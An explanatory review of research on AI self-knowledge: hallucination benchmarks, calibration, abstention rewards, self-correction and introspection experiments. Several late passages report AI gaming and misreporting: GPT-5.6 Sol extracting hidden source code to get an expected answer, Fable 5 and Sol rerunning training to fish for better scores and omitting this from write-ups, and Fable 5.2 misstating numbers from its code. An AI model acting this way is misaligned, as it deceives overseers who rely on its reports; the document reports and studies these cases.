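A model that cannot recall a fact can avoid giving a false answer if it detects the gap and abstains. The most widely cited test of this ability is AA-Omniscience, from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 short questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is what type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on "super.prop". An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and the researchers tried them on leading models to make sure they were hard enough. The models have no search engine, and their prompt instructs them to answer only if they are confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.

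Version 1.1, from October 2026, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected ambiguous ones, so its scores are not comparable with those of the original version. Another language model grades each answer as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of answers with these grades, the two main measures are:

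$$\text{net score}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},\qquad \text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

The net score counts every question, while the hallucination rate counts only those the model did not get right. In early December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* put Claude Fable 5.2 first, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong (79 − 67). Since it did not get 21% of the questions right, its hallucination rate was about 57% (12/21). Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be between 51% and 63%.

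Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of about 4%, so it answered at most 4% of all the questions incorrectly. But its net score was no higher than 64, the third-best on the list, so it got no more than about two thirds of the questions right.

### Why neither number ranks the models

The better model depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score takes off one point for each error, which suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The table compares Fable 5.2 with an invented model that has Argon's hallucination rate and gets half the questions right. The larger penalties are those of the confidence-threshold grading described earlier:

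| | Right | Wrong | Score with penalty 1 | Penalty 3 | Penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Invented cautious model | 50% | 2% | 48 | 44 | 32 |

The cautious model is the better choice once the penalty for an error is about three times the reward for a right answer. This assumes that neither model would change its behaviour if the prompt specified a larger penalty.

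A net score is also uninformative about a model that rarely answers. A program that always abstained would score 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models Jackson and colleagues tested.

The hallucination rate is even less suitable for ranking, because a model with very little knowledge can achieve a low rate by declining nearly every question. In autumn 2026 Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate on the original test, 1%. A model with a low rate can also give more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.5 Haiku had a rate of only 26% in 2025, but it got 16% of the questions right and about 22% wrong.

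Learning new facts can also raise the hallucination rate. On 3,000 questions, Fable 5.2's figures correspond to about 2,370 right answers, 360 wrong ones and 270 that were partly right or not attempted. If it learned the answers to 30 questions it now declines and made no new mistakes, its hallucination rate would rise from 57% (360/630) to 60% (360/600). The company's overall Intelligence Index weights accuracy at 10% and one minus the hallucination rate at 5%, so learning those 30 facts would slightly lower Fable 5.2's score.

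A high hallucination rate need not be a sign of overconfidence, though The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* interprets it as one. Of Fable 5.2's 91 answers that were either right or wrong, 79 (about 87%) were right. If it had been 87% sure of each of those answers, it would have been perfectly calibrated, and answering would have been the right decision under the net score. GPT-5 is a clearer case of excessive guessing. On the original test it got 39% right and about 49% wrong, so it would have scored higher by answering nothing.

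Some scores also include answers from more than one model. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that Claude Fable 5 had sent 9% of the questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The published scores for Fable 5.2 also come from tests that allowed such a fallback.

### How the rates have changed

When the test appeared in November 2025, all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025). Later models did much better, though in different ways. All the figures below come from the original version of the test, and the share of wrong answers follows from the other published figures:

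| | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 49% | 81% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 39% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 49% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

The change from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.1 Pro is the most informative. Artificial Analysis measured almost the same accuracy for both, but the newer model gave far fewer wrong answers. CodingFleet's *AI model hallucination rates 2026*, a software vendor's comparison, lists the newer model's net score as 32.9. If Gemini 3 Pro had reduced its errors this much by declining questions at random, its accuracy would have fallen from 56% to about 32%. The newer model must have been better at choosing which questions to decline, unless it learned many new facts that made up for those it withheld.

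Other developers' models have moved the opposite way. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted more questions than Fable 5 and got more right but also more wrong, so its net score stayed level. Claude Opus 5 also answered more often when unsure, which raised its rate by 14 points to 50%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Its net score still improved by 7 points over Opus 4.8.

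### Rates from other tests

Other tests define "hallucination rate" differently. Vectara, a search company, measures how often a model's summary of a document contains something the document does not support. On that test, CodingFleet reports 9.3% for GPT-5.5 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. On AA-Omniscience, the three lowest rates Artificial Analysis listed in spring 2026 ranged from 17% to 25% and belonged to other models, so GPT-5.5's rate was at least 25%.

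The two figures for GPT-5.5 don't conflict. In the summary test, the facts are in the prompt and the rate is a share of all summaries. In AA-Omniscience, the model has to answer from memory and the rate is a share of its failures. Fable 5.2's 57% would be 12% if Artificial Analysis divided the model's errors by all the questions.

Harvey LAB-AA tests models on realistic legal work. They read case documents and write memos, summaries and contract changes. One language model then lists statements that contradict the documents or have no basis in them, and another removes any that it finds were wrongly listed. A single serious hallucination reduces the score for the whole task to zero, so a long memo has many more chances to fail than a one-line answer. But Artificial Analysis doesn't check citations of statutes or earlier court cases, so an invented precedent, perhaps the most notorious kind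 of legal hallucination, would not count.

Two tests of facts from memory can give different impressions of the same model. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Pro made 35% fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Pro on the part of its FACTS benchmark that tests knowledge without a search engine. On AA-Omniscience, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%. Gemini 3 Pro answered more questions correctly, so it made fewer errors overall, but when it did not have the right answer, it was just as likely to give a wrong one.

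### Measuring confidence

Abstention gives only a yes-or-no measure of a model's confidence. Researchers get a finer measure by assigning a number to each answer. They can ask the model to state its confidence, use the probabilities it assigned to the answer's tokens, or ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree. Many companies do not provide access to token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the computation required.

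The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort *N* answers into groups by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and compute:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Here *n_b* is the number of answers in group *b*, acc is the share of them that are right, and conf is the model's average confidence in them. Suppose a model gives ten answers at 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten at 60% and gets six right. The first group is off by 20 percentage points and the second by none, so the calibration error is 10 points.

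Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, measured this error on PopQA, a set of questions, many of them about obscure facts. When they asked models for their confidence, the error was 17 points for GPT-5 mini, 39 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 53 for Llama 3 8B. For Llama they could also use token probabilities, which were better calibrated, with an error of 44 points.

But token probabilities, the better-calibrated measure, were worse for choosing which answers to withhold. Zong and colleagues withheld Llama's least confident answers, leaving 45% of the questions answered. Using stated confidence, they withheld 64% of the wrong answers and 36% of the right ones, compared with 60% and 45% using token probabilities. A model's confidence figures can therefore help identify doubtful answers even if they are all far too high.

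A model's confidence can also change when the question is reworded. Xin, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction with Paraphrase-Aware Scoring for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, try to make it more stable by returning a list of possible answers instead of a single confidence figure. Suppose that on 90% of test questions a model gave the right option a probability of at least 0.15. For a new question, the method lists every option with a probability of 0.15 or more. If the model gives Canberra 0.70, Sydney 0.20 and Melbourne 0.06, the list contains Canberra and Sydney. About 90% of the lists will include the right answer, as long as the new questions resemble the test questions. A longer list shows greater uncertainty.

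Xin and colleagues trained a small network to estimate the probabilities from hidden states and averaged its estimates over several paraphrases. At their shortest, the resulting lists were a quarter to half as long as those based on the model's own probabilities, and they usually contained the right answer about as often as intended. Most of the improvement came from the trained network, while the paraphrases mainly made the lists more stable. The intended rate is guaranteed only on average, so the lists could still miss the right answer much more often on one subject than on another.

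Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model to estimate its total score before and after a task. In 2025 Trent Cash, Daniel Oppenheimer and colleagues did this with people and chatbots, using tasks such as answering trivia questions and guessing what a drawing showed. Both groups tended to be overconfident beforehand, but people usually lowered their estimates after doing badly. Gemini identified fewer than one of 20 drawings on average, but afterwards estimated that it had identified about 14. The chatbots in that study have long been replaced by newer ones, and guessing drawings is an unusual task for a language model.

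For the leading models of late 2026, there is much more evidence about abstention than about stated confidence. Artificial Analysis runs a very hard exam, HLE-Diamond, whose prompt asks for a confidence figure with each of 1,000 answers, but it reports only how many answers are right. Publishing the calibration errors too would show whether Fable 5.2 stated low confidence in its wrong answers.

### Semantic entropy

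Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2024, measures how much sampled answers differ in meaning, so "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" count as the same answer. A language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other. If *p* with the index *m* is the share of answers with meaning *m*, the semantic entropy is:

$$H=-\sum_{m}p_m\ln p_m$$

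If six of ten answers mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30 nats. Ten answers that all mean Canberra would give 0, even if the model words them differently.

Ten answers that all mean Sydney also give a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect arbitrary errors, which change from one attempt to the next, not mistakes that a model has learned and repeats. This limit may matter more as models improve, because a larger share of their remaining errors will be the repeated kind that Tan and colleagues studied.

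Jannik Kossen and colleagues later trained probes to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, so the model does not have to answer ten times. Adding neutral sentences before the question, as in the test of cross-contextual consistency, strengthens the signal somewhat but still misses any wrong answer that stays the same.

Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, shows how this can happen when sources conflict. The study combined three scores from 0 to 1: agreement among three answers (*A*), agreement after the question was reworded (*P*), and the share of the answer's words that appeared in the supplied text (*C*). A program blocked the answer if this score was above 0.55:

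$$S=1-\frac{A+P+C}{3}$$

When two supplied texts contradicted each other, GPT-4o tended to pick one and repeat it. Its answers were stable and used words from the text, so the program let 70% of them through. Telling GPT-4o to abstain when the evidence was insufficient stopped all these errors. But it also made GPT-4o decline one of the ten questions that the supplied text answered, which never happened with the program alone.

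When Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no text, the program blocked 98–100% of the answers. This is less impressive than it sounds, because *C* is always 0 without a text, so the program would block even three answers that agreed completely unless *P* was at least 0.35. The study also counted every answer as a hallucination, including any that the model correctly recalled from training. It therefore tested whether the program could enforce abstention, but not whether it could tell knowledge from guesses.

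### Rewarding abstention in the prompt

If models guess because guessing is rewarded, they should guess less when abstention is rewarded. Zong and colleagues tested this without retraining the models. In the prompt, they told the models that a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one point and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked for a confidence figure and listed five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. After each abstention, they had the model give its best guess to see whether it would have been right.

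The table gives shares of all PopQA questions, calculated from their results, for an ordinary prompt, for a prompt that simply allows "I don't know", and for the prompt with rewards:

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, ordinary prompt | 45% | 52% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini, abstention allowed | 23% | 6% | 71% |
| GPT-5 mini, abstention rewarded | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, ordinary prompt | 56% | 44% | 0% |
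| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, abstention allowed | 48% | 23% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, abstention rewarded | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary prompt | 31% | 66% | 4% |
| Llama 3 8B, abstention allowed | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B, abstention rewarded | 22% | 23% | 55% |

Rewarding abstention more than halved GPT-5 mini's wrong answers, but it also removed about a fifth of the answers the model would have got right. For Gemini, allowing abstention without rewarding it worked almost as well. Llama became useless when allowed to abstain, because it declined 99.8% of the questions.

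However, the models did not follow the announced rewards very closely. Answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only if the chance *q* of being right satisfies *q* − (1 − *q*) > 0.4, or *q* > 70%. A model that estimated *q* well and answered only in those cases would, on average, get more than 70% of its answers right. GPT-5 mini got 64% right, Gemini 68% and Llama 49%.

The mismatch is obvious when rewards and penalties are more extreme. When Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for an error from 1 point to 100, GPT-5 mini should have answered only if it was more than 99.4% sure, but about 42% of its answers were wrong with either penalty. When they offered 40 points for abstaining and 1 for a right answer, it should never have answered, but it still gave about two thirds of the right answers it could. The model seems to treat the prompt more as a general hint that "I don't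 know" is welcome than as a basis for calculating risks. Kalai and colleagues also found that leading models answered too often when the prompt stated a large penalty.

### Rewarding abstention in training

Training can apply the reward directly. In Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, two small models answered multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. During reinforcement learning, each right answer earned 1 point, each wrong answer lost 1, and "I don't know" earned an amount that the researchers varied. These are the results for Qwen-3 4B:

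| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, abstention not offered | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Before training, abstention offered | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Trained, abstention loses 0.5 | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| Trained, abstention earns 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Trained, abstention earns 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

With the highest reward, the trained model gave about two thirds fewer wrong answers than the untrained model that could not abstain, but its share of right answers was almost 20 percentage points lower. The trained model was more selective, as 82% of the answers it gave were right, compared with 71% for the untrained model that could abstain. But right answers minus wrong answers came to 38 percentage points for both of these models, so the training helped only users who consider a wrong answer more harmful than a right answer is helpful.

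The other model, Granite 3.3 2B, declined every question when abstention earned 0.3 points. This may have been the best policy for a model that could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, although it looks like a failure of training. Granite originally got 47% right, so answering everything would earn an average of −0.06 points per question, compared with 0.3 for always abstaining.

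Training can also reward abstentions only if the model produces some. On open-ended mathematics, Granite answered "I don't know" only 0.03% of the time before reinforcement learning and never afterward. Jha and colleagues overcame this by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the answers. It then abstained on 39% of the mathematics problems. Its wrong answers fell from about 50% to 26%, and its right answers fell from about 50% to 35%. Each test had only around 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

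### How far this supports the incentive explanation

These experiments support the incentive view's central claim that models guess partly because they have learned to. Small changes to the prompt or the reward made models abstain much more often without adding any knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro made far fewer errors than Gemini 3 Pro with almost no loss of accuracy. Gemini 4 Argon's rate of 4% is hard to reconcile with the prediction by Mohsin and colleagues that larger models "fail more confidently". That rate is also evidence against the claim by Ackermann and Emanuilov that a model cannot learn when to abstain, although it does not show how many right answers Argon withholds.

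The evidence is weaker that benchmark scores caused the guessing in the first place. Google has not published an experiment comparing two versions of Gemini that differ only in the reward for abstention, so better knowledge or other changes in training could explain some of the improvement. Two later Claude models, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, guessed more than their predecessors even though AA-Omniscience penalises wrong answers, which shows that rewards for caution do not always reduce guessing. A developer could reasonably choose that behaviour if its customers value an extra right answer more than they mind an extra wrong one.

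Incentives also cannot explain errors that a model makes with complete confidence, since even a larger penalty for wrong answers would not lead it to abstain. Researchers could find out how common such errors are in leading models by asking Fable 5.2 for its confidence in each AA-Omniscience answer. Stronger rewards for abstention should remove many of its wrong answers if most came with low confidence, but if most came with high confidence, the model would need better facts or an outside source to check its answers against.

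## Whether models find and correct their own mistakes

A model that has written a wrong answer can still correct it by reviewing its work. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) divides this into three abilities: detecting that the answer is wrong, locating the mistake and repairing it. Suppose a model adds up a bill for three 12-dollar meals and a 5-dollar tip, miscalculates 3 × 12 as 38, and answers 43. It has to detect that 43 is wrong, locate the mistake in the multiplication, and work out that the total is 41.

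A model can have one of these abilities without the others. Li had three older models review their own wrong solutions to school mathematics problems. Claude 3 Haiku judged only 15 of its 148 wrong solutions to be wrong, but it corrected 43 of them when told to check its work and correct any errors. It probably solved some of them again from scratch without noticing the mistake. GPT-3.5 judged 137 of its 168 wrong solutions to be wrong and corrected 45. Its detection rate is hard to interpret because the test included only wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution wrong would score 100%.

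Li also had the models name the faulty step, then used their answers as hints. Repairs fell from 45 to 26 for GPT-3.5 and from 43 to 19 for Claude, probably because many hints pointed to the wrong step. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that accurate hints can help. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) found that models locate their first mistake more accurately when they reason in clearly separated steps, and that this accuracy improves their repairs.

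### When the answer key does the detecting

Early studies reported large gains from self-correction. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed that some of those gains depended on the answer key. In those cases, researchers had used the key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, so the model revised only wrong answers. Such a test measures whether a model can fix a wrong answer, but not whether it can find one or whether it would change a right answer to a wrong one.

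Huang and colleagues ran up to two rounds of revision with and without the key:

| | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Random guessing would nearly match even the 89.7%. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a program that tried two of the remaining four at random would find the right answer to half the questions GPT-3.5 had missed, raising accuracy to 87.9%.

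Accuracy after a review depends on changes in both directions. If *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, and *w* and *r* are again the chances of switching from right to wrong and from wrong to right, the new accuracy is:

$$a'=a(1-w)+(1-a)\,r$$

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and then reviews its answers. If it corrects 8 of the 20 wrong answers but spoils 8 of the 80 right ones, accuracy stays at 80%. A study that looked only at the wrong answers would report that the model corrects 40% of its mistakes. The more accurate the model is at first, the smaller the share of right answers it can spoil before the review lowers accuracy. If it starts at 98% and corrects mistakes at the same rate, that share is about 0.8%.

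A review also takes extra computation, which a developer could use in other ways. Huang and colleagues had copies of GPT-3.5 criticise each other's answers to school mathematics problems. With nine responses per problem, this method was 83.0% accurate, while a majority vote among nine separate answers was 88.2% accurate.

### What changed with reasoning models

Reasoning models often write "wait" and reconsider before giving a final answer. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this in eight such models on five mathematics benchmarks. The researchers used a language model to mark every point where the reasoning reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection. Over 90% of reflections confirmed the existing answer, and usually less than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflection used 17–48% of the tokens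 and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection is, because a reflection that follows a right answer has no error to correct. When Kang and colleagues stopped Qwen3-8B at its first possible answer, its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Letting it continue therefore removed about a fifth of its errors (3.8 of 19.1 percentage points). The true share may be a little lower, because the small model used to time the stop probably cut some reasoning short.

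*REIN* (2026) describes a method that trains models to reflect and to abstain. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%), for a net gain of only 60 correct answers out of 3,201. The models abstained on many of the other wrong drafts.

Reasoning models may make many of their corrections before they reach a first answer, and Kang and colleagues' method does not count these as reflection. *FoE* (2026) compared the successive solutions a model writes to the same problem. In the first solution, 67% of the model's responses to errors were genuine corrections and 32% were fake. By the last solution, nearly all were fake. Kang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of two models' first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, but increased the gain from later reflection by only 0.3 and 0.1 points.

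Training on examples of successful correction did not help either. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B either on reasoning that corrected a wrong answer or on reasoning that only confirmed a right one. The model followed a wrong answer with a right one 5.3% of the time after the first kind of training and 5.0% after the second. What the model does during a review may matter more. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that reasoning models mostly check whether a result looks right and seldom work out why it went wrong. Prompting them to look for the cause and change their approach turned some failed corrections into successful ones. But the researchers added that prompt only after a wrong answer, so the models did not have to detect the errors themselves.

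### The same mistake under another name

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether models correct an error more readily when it seems to be someone else's. In one condition, the user asks what 1 + 1 is and adds that the answer is 3. In the other, the user asks only the question, and the software inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Tsui measures the difference as:

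$$\text{blind spot}=1-\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{right}\mid\text{error in the user's message})}$$

A model that recovers from 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own has a blind spot of 75%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%.

Tsui attributes this blind spot to post-training data, which consists mostly of polished replies written by people and models. In most of the ordinary datasets examined, the typical reply contained no words such as "wait" or "however", compared with 30 to 170 in two datasets written by reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of those two reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding "Wait" after the error also worked, without any training. It raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy with reasoning switched off from 4.5% to 79.3%, close to the 89.4% the model reached with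 reasoning on. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Post-training therefore seems able to remove most of this failure, even though the models still predict one token at a time.

However, the two conditions differ in more than whose error it is. A user's message calls for a reply, whereas "The answer is 3" may look like a finished reply. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate these two explanations. The effect was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. Models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these when they appeared in the user's message, and may have caught some only because they had another try. "Wait" could also do harm after a right answer, just as "Are you sure?" lowered accuracy in the experiments by He and colleagues.

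Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They planted errors in open models' written reasoning and found that the models often corrected them, even without training for long reasoning. A model has more room to recover from an error in the middle of a solution than from one in a finished answer, which may explain part of the disagreement.

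Models also judge their own work leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), they rated their earlier outputs more favourably than identical outputs attributed to other models. A developer will probably get a stricter code review by not telling the model that it wrote the code.

### A task with rules but no single answer

Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight leading models of that year, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the more open-ended task of supplying four trick questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people think past a tempting wrong answer. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball cost 110 cents together and the bat costs 100 cents more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Each question the models supplied needed a tempting wrong answer and a single right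 one, and they were not allowed to reuse published items from the test. In one version of the task, the models invented the questions, and in the other they looked for existing ones that the test does not include.

The software told the model which items had failed. The model then explained each failure, wrote itself some advice and tried again. Overall, the share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%. The last column below shows what would happen if the model learned nothing and each retry simply had the same chance as a first attempt:

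| | Valid at first | Valid after reflection | Expected from a second try alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing questions | 17% | 28% | 31% |
| Finding questions | 29% | 60% | 49% |

When models invented questions, reflection did no better than expected from a second try. It seemed to help them find existing questions. But simply asking models to replace the failed items worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice.

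When a retry failed, it broke the same kind of rule as before 85% of the time. Chance alone would produce 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. In one striking case, o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads and reasoned, wrongly, that it was not part of the test. After the item failed, the model defended the riddle and chose it again.

The software identified the failed items and kept the valid ones, so the experiment did not test whether models would notice a bad question themselves or spoil a good one. Scores could only stay the same or rise. They also depend on three LLM judges, any one of which could reject an item. The judges' verdicts agreed only moderately with those of human reviewers.

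### Tests and proof checkers

Programmers check code with tests, which run it on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, and it reports where a step fails. These tools detect errors and largely locate them, so the model mainly has to fix them.

Models now do very well on tasks where success is easy to verify. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. AI systems have also proved theorems that had been open for decades, and a proof checker has accepted some of these proofs. Results are weaker where success is hard to verify. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws the same contrast. When Hong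 (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, none met Epoch's standard for an employee. However, these tasks differ from coding problems in many ways, so the lack of a checker may not be the main reason for the weaker results.

A model can succeed with a checker without monitoring itself, because the checker identifies the correct attempt. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of being right, a model that keeps trying will succeed within 300 attempts about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Leading models surely do more than retry on a long proof, where a blind attempt has almost no chance of being right. They may well notice many of their own mistakes, but the final success rate doesn't measure how many.

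To separate the two, researchers could have a model write 20 solutions to each problem and then choose one without running the checker. Suppose each solution has an independent 20% chance of being right. A random choice would be right 20% of the time, and the checker would find a right solution 99% of the time. If the model's choices were right nearly as often as the checker's, the model would be good at detecting errors. If they were right about 20% of the time, its success would depend on the checker. The researchers could then have the model revise a mixture of right and wrong solutions, with and without the checker's messages, and count how many wrong solutions became right and how many right ones became wrong.

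A model can also pass a check without solving the problem. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. Proof checkers are harder to cheat, but they verify only the formal statement, which may differ from the theorem the mathematician intended.

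### Problems that a model notices but does not report

A model may detect a flaw in its work but omit the flaw from its final report. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a method for post-training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved none.

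Fable 5 and Sol both reported results that overstated how well their methods worked. They repeated nearly identical training runs, which gave random variation more chances to produce a high score. If scores vary with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will typically be about 1.2 points above the average even if the method does nothing. Both models recognised this in their written reasoning. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. Both write-ups also presented the methods as more original than they were.

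Owen and Bye do not know whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Better error detection would not have fixed these reports, since the models had already identified the problem. Training that rewards a good score could produce this behaviour for much the same reason that it rewards a confident guess. The newer Fable 5.2 may have a similar fault. In a tentative forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports that the model claimed to have used slightly different numbers from those in its code. Comparing the model's description with the code revealed the discrepancy, which a reader who had only the description would have missed.

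## Whether models can report on their own internal states

A model's descriptions of its hidden states are harder to check than its descriptions of its code, which anyone can read. Its training text contains many descriptions by people of their own thoughts, and the model can imitate these whether or not it has any access to its hidden states.

### Two conditions

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for a test of introspection. The first is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something in the hidden states that nobody could work out from the input alone. A model that calls a question difficult does not meet this condition if the question looks difficult to everyone.

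The second condition is second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a representation of another of the model's own representations, such as "my answer was a guess". First-order representations are about the task, such as which city is Australia's capital. Using hidden states is not enough to meet this condition, since every layer of a network does that. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive computes the label from its hidden states, but this is not considered introspection.

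Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simple rule. Suppose researchers alter a model by adding numbers to its hidden states, and a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever the length of a hidden state exceeds 10. If the ordinary hidden state is (3, 4), its length is 5. Adding (2, 8) gives (5, 12), which has a length of 13, so the program detects the change. The program has privileged access because the input stayed the same, but, like a thermostat, it does not represent its own states. Accurate reports therefore cannot establish the second condition. Researchers need cases where such a rule and a real self-monitor would give different reports, and ultimately evidence about how the model works inside.

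This is a demanding standard, and Singh and colleagues concede that they have no direct test for it. Most of the researchers they criticise define introspection by what a model can do.

### Adding a concept to the hidden states

The best-known positive evidence comes from Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which Anthropic first published in October 2025. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. The result is a vector *v* that stands for bread. Lindsey then added it to the hidden states *h* at one layer during an unrelated conversation:

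$$h'=h+\alpha v$$

The number α sets the strength of the injection. A researcher tells the model that on half the trials they will inject a "thought" into its mind, and asks whether it detects one and what it is about. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent and reported an injected thought before naming the right concept. The order mattered because a model that first wrote about bread and then remarked on it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

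Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. None of the released Claude models reported an injection in 100 trials without one, though the true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 3%. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones produced garbled text.

Lindsey ruled out two simple explanations for the model's reports of injected concepts. The injected vectors did not raise the rate of "yes" on unrelated questions whose answer was "no", so they were not just making the model say "yes" to everything. The model also still detected 18% of injections when the prompt let it talk about any concept if it had noticed nothing, so it was not claiming to notice something just so that it could mention the injected concept, such as bread. It did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing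 anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to ordinary use. Lindsey asked the model what word a sentence brought to mind, forced it to answer "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Normally the model called the answer an accident. If Lindsey had injected the bread vector while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often said it had meant to answer "bread", and sometimes invented a reason. Injecting the vector after the forced answer did not have this effect. The text of the conversation was the same each time, so the model must have used its earlier hidden states to decide what it had intended.

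### Models that predict themselves

Researchers can also look for privileged access without altering a model. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second model to predict the first one's behaviour from a record of it. Every model predicted itself better than other models could, whereas the two would be expected to do equally well if self-prediction relied only on the training data. The researchers trained pairs of models in both directions, so the result did not simply reflect which model was more capable. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, describe the advantage as small and limited to short tasks.

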